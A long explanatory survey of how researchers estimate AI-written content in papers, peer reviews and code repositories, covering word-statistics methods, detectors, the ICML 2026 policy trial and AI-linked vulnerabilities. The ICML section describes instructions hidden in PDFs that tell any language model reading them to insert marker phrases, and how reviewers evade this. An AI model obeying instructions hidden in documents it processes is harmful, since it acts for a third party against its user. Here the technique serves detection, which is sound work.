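People who read a lot of AI text may also begin to write like it. Pew found that em dashes appeared about twice as often on recent web pages as in 2023, and that the use of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. These counts include AI-generated pages, so they don't show how much human writers have changed. If human writers did pick up such habits, a classifier's false positive rate could rise from 1% to 3% without anyone noticing. A flagged share of 10% would then mean a true share of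 8%, rather than the 10% it would mean at the lower rate.

Tests on text from before ChatGPT cannot detect a rise in a classifier's false positive rate on newer human writing. Researchers can no longer assume that newer text from the web is human, so they need to commission human-written text for these tests. One recent benchmark, AITDNA, includes 95 English texts that recruited authors wrote without AI, but with so few texts, even a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3% would probably mean only one or two extra errors.

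## Word statistics in scientific papers and peer reviews

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection AI wrote without classifying each document. Language models use certain words more often than people do, so widespread AI use changes how often those words appear across the collection, and the size of the change indicates the AI share. Scientific papers and peer reviews suit this approach because large archives of them date from long before ChatGPT. Published estimates range from 6.5–16.9% of the text of reviews at four AI conferences in 2023–24 to 89% of open-access biomedical papers at the end of 2025. AI use grew quickly over that period, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of sentences, the second is a share of papers, and they come from different methods.

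### The mixture estimate

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated a set of peer reviews as a mixture, in which AI produced an unknown share α of the sentences and people wrote the rest. They estimated α in four steps:

1. They collected about 40,000 reviews from before ChatGPT, all for ICLR, a machine learning conference. They then had a language model review papers under the same instructions as the human reviewers.
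2. For each adjective, they counted the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contained it. Adjectives gave steadier results than verbs, nouns or adverbs.
3. From these shares they calculated two probabilities for each sentence x in the reviews under study. P(x) is the probability of its particular set of adjectives in human writing, and Q(x) is the same for AI writing.
4. They chose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the one that maximises

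Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a single word. Suppose it occurs in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and a researcher finds it in 4% of the sentences under study. With an AI share of α, the expected frequency is 0.02(1 − α) + 0.10α. The sum is highest when this equals the observed 0.04, so

α = (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 25%

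This is the same formula that corrects a classifier's count for its errors. The word works like a very poor classifier, with a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 10%. It is useless for judging one sentence, but over many sentences it can give a precise estimate. With 1,000 sentences, the estimate would have a 95% range of about 10% to 40% from chance alone. With 100,000, the range shrinks to between 23.5% and 26.5%.

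Using many words separates AI writing from human writing more clearly. If a second adjective occurs in 1% of human sentences and 3% of AI sentences, and the two adjectives occur independently, a sentence with both is 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing. Real adjectives are not fully independent, so Liang and colleagues checked the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference. A classifier they trained on the same data was off by up to 6.2 points on the ICLR mixtures.

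In real reviews, the estimated AI share rose after ChatGPT's release from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR, from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL. The pre-release figures should all have been close to zero, so they give a rough idea of the method's error. The share was 16.9% at EMNLP, a language-processing conference with no earlier reviews to compare. Reviews for 15 *Nature* journals showed no significant rise.

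The estimated share was higher in reviews that arrived within three days of the deadline and in reviews without scholarly citations. This fits the idea that hurried reviewers turned to ChatGPT, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the same reviewers might have left out citations without it.

The weakest part of the method is Q, because nobody knows exactly which models reviewers use or what they ask for. If the AI sentences in the one-word example really contained the word 6% of the time instead of 10%, the same observation would mean an AI share of 50%. When two teams used mixture models on computer science abstracts from early 2024, one estimated an AI share of 35% and the other 18%. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the gap to the teams' choice of prompts and models. A test on known mixtures can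 miss this kind of error if its AI text comes from the same model and prompt as the training text. Liang and colleagues tried a different prompt, and their estimates stayed accurate.

The method also works outside science. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* applies it to consumer complaints, job postings and press releases. On known mixtures of company press releases, its estimates were off by less than 3.3 points.

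### Excess vocabulary

The second method needs no AI-written examples. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The paper used 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to calculate the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. It then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's frequency in 2024.

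The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted. If nothing else caused the increase, AI must have helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is higher because some AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word, and others would have contained it anyway. For example, suppose a word appears in 40% of human abstracts and 70% of AI-assisted ones. If half of all abstracts are AI-assisted, the word appears in 55% of the total, which is only 15 points above the human rate.

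Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set gives a higher lower bound than counting a single word. For a set of 291 rarer words, the share of abstracts containing at least one was 13.6 percentage points above the trend. For a separate set of ten common words, such as "crucial", "notably" and "within", it was 13.4 points above. The average of the two is the often-quoted lower bound of 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

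Words become fashionable for many reasons, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years. During the pandemic, up to 190 words a year appeared unusually often, nearly all of them about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, and 379 of them were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and it is hard to think of a new research topic that would explain that increase.

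In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) searched the full text of papers from all fields and assumed that, without AI, the use of each group of words would have kept growing at its fastest recent rate. In 2024, about 730,000 more papers than expected contained at least two of eight marker words, which is 12.2% of that year's papers. As a control, Gray repeated the search with "red", "blue" and "yellow", because the database might have made more full texts searchable. The surplus was 0.6% for papers with any of the colours and slightly below zero for papers with at least two.

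### From 13.5% to 89%

Two of the three authors of the 89% estimate also worked on the 13.5% one, and they started from the same 379 style words. The main change is in how they turn a surplus into a share. A paper that would have contained a marker word anyway cannot add to the surplus, so they compare the surplus with the papers that would not have contained one. If q is the observed share of papers with the word and p is the expected share, then

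α ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%. The 17-point surplus is 25% of the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, so the share of abstracts written with AI assistance is at least 25%.

The bound equals the true share if every AI-assisted paper contains a marker. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried word sets of different sizes, counting the papers that contained at least one word from each set, and kept the highest statistically reliable bound. They argue that nearly all AI-assisted papers contain a word from the best set, so the bound is close enough to serve as an estimate. They applied this method to 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025.

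| Source | Share of what? | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in reviews at four AI conferences | 2023–24 | 6.5–16.9% |
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Gray | Full papers in all fields | 2024 | About 12%, as a surplus |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, full text | 2024 | 52% |
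| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, full text | December 2025 | 89% |

Much of the difference between 13.5% and 89% comes from how AI use was measured. For abstracts from the same year, the new method gives 31% instead of 13.5%, although the two collections differ somewhat. Moving from abstracts to full papers raises the figure to 52%, since a paper counts if AI helped with any section. Only the rise from 52% to 89% is a change over time.

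The 89% is also the share of papers with signs of AI help anywhere in them, not the share of text that AI wrote. Holzwarth and colleagues compared random 255-word extracts and estimated that, in December 2025, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections had signs of AI use.

The conference figures are shares of sentences, so they understate the share of reviews that involved AI. If AI produced a third of the sentences in each review it was used for, the 10.6% figure for ICLR would mean that AI was used for about 32% of its reviews.

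### Words that authors avoid or pick up

In March and April 2024, researchers published the first lists of words that AI overuses. Gray recounts that several of those words then levelled off or declined, while less famous markers kept becoming more common. Authors had evidently started to remove the famous ones. Gray suggests also tracking words that AI uses unusually rarely, since deleting "delve" is easier than adding missing words naturally.

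Differences in how well authors edit could distort comparisons between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean papers in 2025 had signs of AI help, compared with 28% of British ones. British authors may use AI less, or may be quicker to notice and cut unnatural phrases. The British figure is also less certain because 91% of British papers already contained at least one marker word from the set in 2022, which leaves few papers in which a change could show.

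Human writers can also adopt AI's vocabulary, which would raise the estimates. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers, it was accurate to within two points, but the simulation supplied the human word frequencies. In the real study, the researchers had to project these frequencies from those of 2018–2022.

The result is quite sensitive to that projection. For the country comparison, the team used a fixed set of words, and 95% of all papers in 2025 contained at least one. Their estimate of 68% AI use implies that they expected about 84% of papers to contain one without AI. If changes in human writing had raised that share to 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%. Both Holzwarth and colleagues and Kobak and colleagues believe that human writing changes more slowly than this, but neither team measured it. There is reason for caution, because in Ren and colleagues'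 test on older abstracts, a decade of ordinary change looked like 15.1% AI use.

Surveys give some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing, close to the 77% of papers that Holzwarth and colleagues estimate involved AI over the whole year. The two figures could differ even if both were accurate, because a paper counts if any of its authors used AI. For example, if 40% of researchers used AI on every paper, independently of one another, 92% of five-author papers would involve it.

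Some words thought to mark AI-written text are also poor markers. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Matsui that compared 135 supposed marker words with a control group of words and found a meaningful rise in the use of 103.

### Polishing and authorship

None of these counts can establish who had the ideas. Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite a sentence about the education and smoking habits of people in a medical study. The original began with "Additionally", one of the ten common markers in the 13.5% estimate. Asked for better fluency, the model changed it to "Moreover". Asked for a version that would appeal to reviewers, it began the sentence with "Notably", another of the ten. The figures in the sentence stayed the same each time. A light edit can therefore add, remove or swap markers even when the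 research behind the sentence is entirely human.

The mixture method is less sensitive to light editing. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of human reviews, the estimated AI share barely rose. But when they reduced human reviews to outlines and had a model expand them again, the method counted the result as AI text. The method therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who forms every judgement alone and has ChatGPT turn the notes into paragraphs from one who never read the paper and had ChatGPT write the whole review. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

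### Peer reviews in 2026

Recent estimates for peer review come mostly from classifiers. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) suggests that AI text is becoming more common in reviews, based on samples from ICLR and *Nature Communications*. It labels each review either "human" or "AI", and acknowledges that this probably misses many reviews in which a person made the judgements and AI polished the text.

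For ICLR 2026, Pangram estimated that AI had fully generated about 21% of the official reviews, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's EditLens with a detector designed for peer reviews, on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers:

| Detector | AI-generated | AI-refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

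The two detectors give similar estimates of the share of reviews that involved AI, 56% and 66%. Their estimates of the share written entirely by AI differ by a factor of nearly five, and that share matters most to an author who wants a human reviewer. Nobody knows the true figures for these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is more accurate.

ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, provides much better evidence because its organisers ran an experiment. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of these reviewers were willing to work under either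 policy, and all of their assigned papers allowed AI use.

The conference ended up with three measures of how many people broke the ban:

- The organisers hid an instruction in each PDF, telling any language model that read it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases.
- In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model.
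- Pangram's classifier judged only 48% of a sample of reviews from the randomly assigned group to be human-written, which leaves 52% as AI-generated or mixed.

The hidden phrases are the strongest evidence against an individual reviewer. The organisers put the chance of even one false alarm among all 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, and they rejected 497 papers by reviewers who were caught. However, a reviewer can avoid detection by pasting in the paper's text without the hidden instruction or by deleting the phrases from the review. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using a language model, but the method flagged only 2.9% of reviews.

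The true rate of rule-breaking probably lies between the survey's estimate and the classifier's 52%. The survey may understate it because fewer than one in ten reviewers responded, those already caught were excluded, and some people won't admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. The 52% may be too high because the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers, and heavy use of one could make a review look mixed.

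### Did AI change which papers got in?

Kim and colleagues also used random assignment to measure how the policies affected decisions. Among the papers whose authors accepted AI use, they moved a random tenth to the ban and compared them with the rest. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing them rated them very slightly higher.

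This is strong evidence that the policy made little difference to scores. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because many reviewers under both policies used it. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, so the policy may have changed AI use in only about one review in eight. In 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores was −0.07 to 0.07 points. If the policy changed AI use in only one review in eight, AI could have raised or lowered those reviews' scores by about half a point without the trial detecting it. If the survey is more accurate and the policy changed about 69% of reviews, that limit is about a tenth of a point.

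For this reason, the trial does not necessarily contradict Russo Latona and colleagues, who concluded in a 2025 paper that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and acceptance rates. Kim and colleagues also warn that the senior reviewers' ratings may favour long, fluent reviews over accurate ones.

### Declared use in mathematics

Word statistics can miss AI's contribution to research altogether. If a model finds a proof and a mathematician writes it up, the wording may be ordinary. The alternative is to look at what authors disclose, but they used to disclose almost nothing. Gray notes that searches of two large databases found fewer than 500 papers from 2023 that acknowledged using generative AI. Gray had earlier estimated that at least 60,000 papers from that year were AI-assisted.

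Disclosure is now much more common in mathematics. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all 152 new arXiv papers in two fields from one week of September 2026 and recorded what each said about AI. Of these, 53 (35%) disclosed AI use for the mathematics itself, eight disclosed only other uses, such as language editing, six stated that no AI was used, and 85 (56%) had no statement.

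If the statements are honest, between 35% and 91% of the papers used AI for the mathematics, depending on how many of the papers without a statement did so. Among papers with a statement, the share was 79%. That is probably higher than the share among all the papers, because authors who did not use AI have less reason to mention it. De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement, so a later count of the same papers would find more statements.

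Two fields in one week are a small sample, and the share may be quite different elsewhere in mathematics. Declared use will probably keep rising even if actual use does not, because the publisher Springer has told at least one journal's editors that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year.

### More papers, and less informative prose

The fact that most papers involve AI does not show whether science has gained or lost. The largest study of the consequences is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Science*, 2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for social science). They used word frequencies to detect AI help in abstracts, and treated each author's first flagged paper as the point when that author adopted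 AI. They compared each author's monthly output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

After researchers adopted AI, their output was 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN. The increase was between 43% and 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24% and 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that AI helps most where writing in English takes the most effort.

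Kusumegi and colleagues state that their design does not establish cause and effect. An author can be flagged only after posting a paper, so authors who post more are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human abstracts, an author with two papers would have about a 10% chance of being wrongly counted as an AI adopter, and an author with ten papers would have about a 40% chance. The comparison removes stable differences between authors, but it can't fully correct for a busy period that both raises output and gives the detector more papers to flag. An author may also start using AI because several projects are ready to write up. The direction of the result is plausible and held up under different detection thresholds, but the true effect could be considerably smaller than 36–60%.

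Kusumegi and colleagues had no direct measure of preprint quality, so they checked whether each preprint since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They also scored the complexity of its writing from the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

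Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. The data fit that conclusion, but they do not show that AI made any paper worse. Researchers with weak results may leave more of the writing to AI, which would make the text more complex. In either case, an editor who takes sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work will now often be wrong. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt the researchers whose output AI seems to have raised most.

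There is better evidence that AI search leads people to a wider range of literature. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million visits to arXiv to compare people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after the launch. Visits from Bing to books rose by 26% relative to those from Google, and the papers that Bing users opened became slightly newer and less cited. Individual scientists didn't choose the launch date, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the output figures, although the chatbot may also have attracted a different kind of user to Bing. After adopting AI, authors also became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer.

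## AI-written code in public repositories

Software projects keep a much better record of their history than web pages or papers do. A repository stores a project's files and every change saved to them. Each saved change, called a commit, has a date, an author and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to a project, which other developers can review first.

With this history, researchers can sometimes follow AI-written code from the tool that wrote it to the publication of a security flaw in it. By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools in this way. The true number is probably several times higher, because most AI-written code has no label, and attempts to recognise it from the code alone have had very mixed results.

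### Signatures in commits

A commit message can end with a line that begins "Co-authored-by" and gives a name and an email address. Programmers use these lines, called trailers, to share credit, and coding tools such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot add them too. Some AI agents also commit from their own accounts.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched for such signatures in public activity on GitHub, the largest host of repositories, from January 2024 to March 2026. They found 587,118 repositories with a possible match and excluded the 98% that had fewer than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. They then scanned the full histories of the rest and dropped projects without Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, leaving 6,699 repositories with traces of 29 AI tools. Most of their analysis covers the five most common tools, whose signatures appear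 on 302,579 usable commits.

These signatures rarely give false alarms. The researchers checked 100 of the commits by hand and confirmed 99, and the other's repository had disappeared. But they checked the commits' metadata and messages, which show that a tool took part, not how many lines it wrote. Other signs are even weaker. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that an instruction file for AI agents shows that a project is ready for them, but doesn't prove that an agent wrote any particular line.

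Searches for AI signatures miss AI-written code far more often than they wrongly include human-written code. *LLMVul* (2026) scanned 321,000 commits in 1,200 repositories for AI-attributed C and C++ code and found a sign of AI in only 2.2% of them, including phrases that developers typed themselves, such as "generated with ChatGPT". Code pasted from a chat window has no commit trailer, and developers who work with an agent can delete the one it adds.

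Trends in commits signed by AI tools are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found a sharp increase in these commits from mid-2025. AI use probably did grow, but some developers may also have switched from autocomplete tools, which leave no trailer in the commit message, to agents that do.

### Comments that credit a tool

Developers also mention AI in comments, which are notes inside the code that the computer ignores. Unlike a trailer, which covers a whole commit, a comment can identify a single function.

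Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for 66 phrases such as "by ChatGPT". They narrowed 44,616 files to 19,816 in which AI appeared to have written some of the code, then worked out which function or file each matching comment described. They checked samples by hand and confirmed that the comment credited AI with the code for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 whole files.

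The filtering matters because a plain search returns many false matches, including comments by people named Claude. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) collected 35,361 comments that appeared to credit AI for their *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*. While selecting 500 valid comments by hand, their annotators discarded 173 false matches, about a quarter of those they read.

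Comments and trailers also record different kinds of AI use. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used a comment search from February 2024, in which ChatGPT accounted for 92% of the files. Claude and Copilot together account for 85% of the signed commits studied by Liu and colleagues, and ChatGPT is not among the five tools in that study. The different dates explain part of the gap. But a person has to decide to write a comment, so comments mostly mark code that someone copied from a chatbot and thought worth labelling, while trailers mostly mark the work of agents.

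### Two classifiers with opposite results

Researchers need a classifier to find AI code that has neither a comment nor a trailer. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) presented the best-known one in the preprint *Who is using AI to code?*, and a revised version of the paper appeared in *Science* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026). They trained the classifier on pairs of Python functions, one written by a human and one by AI. The human functions came mostly from 2018, before capable code generators existed. To produce the AI functions, one language model described each human function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Using two models kept the AI version from copying the original too closely.

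The classifier's area under the curve was 0.964 in the preprint, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen AI function a higher score than a randomly chosen human one 96.4% of the time. Its error rate is a separate measure that depends on the cut-off. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of human functions would catch roughly 80% of AI ones.

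The *Science* version applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024. heise online's *AI in software dev* gives the figures for the other five countries: 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Among US developers, the share was 37% for those who had just joined GitHub and 27% for the most experienced. The researchers inferred gender from first names, which shows how much these records can reveal about individuals, and found no difference between men and women.

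Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing each developer's commits across quarters. Going from no AI use to the US average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% for experienced developers. Beginners used AI more, but their commits did not increase significantly.

A test in the preprint makes it less likely that the classifier itself created this link. In the years before AI coding tools, when every flag was a false positive, the share of a developer's code that was flagged did not predict output. The link could still have another explanation, such as developers both committing more and using AI more when they start a new project. More commits also may not mean more useful software. Errors in measuring AI use probably pull the estimate down, so the true association could be larger than 3.6%.

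The numbers also changed between versions. In the preprint, which used a larger set of commits, the estimated increase in output was 2.4% and the newcomers' AI share was 41%. The ranking of countries and the gap between newcomers and veterans are therefore more dependable than any single percentage. All of these figures are two years old and predate the surge in signed commits.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*. They ran an existing detector, DetectCodeGPT, on yearly snapshots of eight well-known projects from October 2021 to October 2025. The share of code it flagged as AI-made fell over time in four of the eight.

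Taken literally, this would mean that those projects had a higher share of AI code a year before ChatGPT than in 2025. In October 2021, Copilot was available only as a preview. Most of what the detector flagged in that first snapshot was almost certainly human code, so the decline is weak evidence about AI use. Ji and colleagues had no code of known origin from these projects for setting a cut-off, so they used one derived from the detector's own test data. For this reason, they describe all their findings as indirect evidence.

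DetectCodeGPT inserts random spaces and line breaks into a piece of code and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the code. A large drop suggests that AI wrote the code. But people also write very regular code, and many projects run automatic formatters that give everyone's code the same spacing, so a method like this could misclassify code. Ji and colleagues found that the flagged code was often in software tests, which tend to be repetitive whoever writes them.

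For comments, they could measure the errors. They tuned Binoculars, the open classifier that other researchers have used on web pages, on comments of known origin. Even at the best cut-off, it wrongly flagged 71 of 225 human comments (32%) as AI-written. In a project with only human comments, about a third would therefore appear to be AI-written.

DetectCodeGPT flagged 10.79% of the faulty files from one vulnerability database as likely to be AI-made, but this result is hard to interpret because the detector's false positive rate on such files is unknown.

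A code classifier can give a reasonable estimate of the average share of AI-written code if its developers train it on labelled examples in the right language and check it on code written before AI coding tools. Daniotti and colleagues' estimate for US developers passes this check, since it starts at about 0% in 2020. Ji and colleagues could have made the same check by running DetectCodeGPT on older snapshots of the eight projects.

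### What defects the code brings

Liu and colleagues ran static analysis, which checks code for known bad patterns without running it, on the files before and after each signed commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such issues, but 91% of the commits introduced none. The other 27,677 commits averaged more than 17 each.

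Most of the issues (89.3%) were code smells, such as unused variables, which make software harder to maintain but don't break it. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. When the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm.

In an Intel camera project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and a test script crashed until a maintainer fixed it three weeks later. In a Microsoft data tool, Copilot inserted a user-supplied name directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker run their own commands. That code stayed in place for several weeks.

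AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 versus 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Deleting a faulty function counts as fixing it, which inflates the number of fixes.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the introduced issues they could track were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. This suggests that most issues disappear within a few months and the rest tend to stay, although the older issues come from different projects and earlier tools. The software was wrong about whether an issue had survived in 15 of 99 cases, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

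Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on human commits, so their figures can't show whether AI code is worse than human code. Two other studies compared them. Mao and colleagues matched AI code with human code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first labelled AI commit. *SWE-chat* (2026) compared human-only commits, collaborative commits and "vibe-coded" commits, where the developer left the coding to an AI agent.

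| Comparison | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues: all alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| Mao and colleagues: high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| *SWE-chat*: new security findings per 1,000 lines, vibe-coded commits | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| *SWE-chat*: new security findings per 1,000 lines, collaborative commits | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The two studies used different analysis tools, so the figures can be compared only within each row. In the first row, about 70% of AI's advantage comes from human code having more unused or ineffective parts. For serious flaws, Mao and colleagues found practically no difference, while *SWE-chat* reports almost four times as many security findings in vibe-coded commits as in human ones.

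Human review could explain both results. The code in Mao and colleagues' study came from developers who had read it closely enough to label it, and in *SWE-chat* the collaborative commits were nearly as clean as the human ones. But neither study assigned tasks at random, so differences between tasks could also explain the results. People may have agents build whole new applications, which involve more file handling and database access, and make small, safe edits themselves.

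Defect rates also vary by programming language. Schreiber and Tippe found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of AI-credited files overall, but they found at least one in 16–18% of the Python files, compared with about 9% of the JavaScript files. Mao and colleagues found that AI code had more alerts than human code in C, but fewer in several other languages. An overall defect rate can therefore change just because the mix of languages changes.

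AI-written pull requests can introduce new problems even when they are meant to improve security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 675 such pull requests and found that 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new issue. The most common was a text-matching pattern so inefficient that an attacker could use it to freeze the program.

Mao and colleagues found that AI and human code differed little in the first week after a commit, but over 90 days developers made more follow-up changes to the AI code, mostly in a small number of cases. Developers also change AI code for reasons other than repair. Al Mujahid and colleagues looked at the first change developers made to 12,996 pieces of AI-credited code and found that the most common reasons were tidying up and adding features, though bug fixes were also frequent.

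### From a published vulnerability back to a commit

A static analysis alert is only a warning, and many such warnings concern code that no attacker could exploit. A published vulnerability is stronger evidence because someone has found a specific flaw in a specific product and described it. Vibe Security Radar starts from these reports and works backwards:

1. It collects advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, from several databases. Many have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw.
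2. It looks for the commit that fixed the flaw.
3. It uses "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from.
4. It checks that earlier commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools.
5. A language model reads both commits and judges whether the earlier one really introduced the flaw.

One case is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The program was supposed to accept messages only from approved people, but it checked display names, which users can change. An attacker could get past the check by using an approved person's ID as a display name. The tracker links the faulty code to Claude Code.

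Errors in the last two steps can make the tracker miss cases or count false ones. It misses a case if a developer has deleted the signature. If an AI commit only moved or reformatted an old line, git blame may identify that commit as the source, and the language model has to detect the mistake.

Georgia Tech's April 2026 announcement, *Bad Vibes*, uses a slightly smaller count of 74 cases and rates 14 of them critical and 25 high risk. Only 18 of the 74 date from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

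The tracker could find a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned, which left about 11,200 that it could trace. The 78 linked to AI are about 0.7% of those, and that share excludes all AI code without a signature. Dividing 78 by all the scanned advisories gives 0.17%, which understates AI's share because it includes advisories the tracker couldn't trace.

Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count of 74 is a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because someone has removed most of the traces of AI use. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the real total is 5 to 10 times the detected one, or roughly 370 to 740.

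That estimate is plausible but rests on a guess about how much of OpenClaw was written by AI. The project also accounts for about a quarter of the confirmed cases. If many security researchers examined it in early 2026, that could explain part of the steep rise between January and March. The counts can't be used to rank AI tools, since Claude Code and Copilot lead partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

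Even so, no other kind of AI output leaves such a complete public record. The evidence for the Rybar tweets ended at view counts. With code, a researcher can often establish which tool helped write it, when it entered the project, how long the flaw stayed there, who confirmed the flaw and how they fixed it. Developers keep these records because they need them for their own work.

Traces usually find vulnerabilities but no resulting harm, because attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities. Zhao says in the Georgia Tech announcement that the vulnerabilities lead to breaches, but the announcement doesn't describe one. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. At that rate, they would have exploited about one of the 78. Even a confirmed attack wouldn't show whether a human programmer would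 have made the same mistake, and the nearly equal rates of high-risk alerts that Mao and colleagues found suggest that a human often would have.

### Why recorded vulnerabilities are rising

By mid-November 2026, the number of vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. According to Clubic, the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The increase doesn't measure bad AI code, however, because AI also finds flaws, including ones that people wrote many years ago.

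Suppose a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws, all human mistakes, and researchers find five a year. If AI tools help them find 50 a year, the number of flaws recorded each year rises tenfold even though nobody has written new code. The program is probably safer as a result, as long as its maintainers can keep up with the repairs. AI helps with repairs too, and *Agents on the Patch Path* found signs of AI agents in commits that fix published vulnerabilities.

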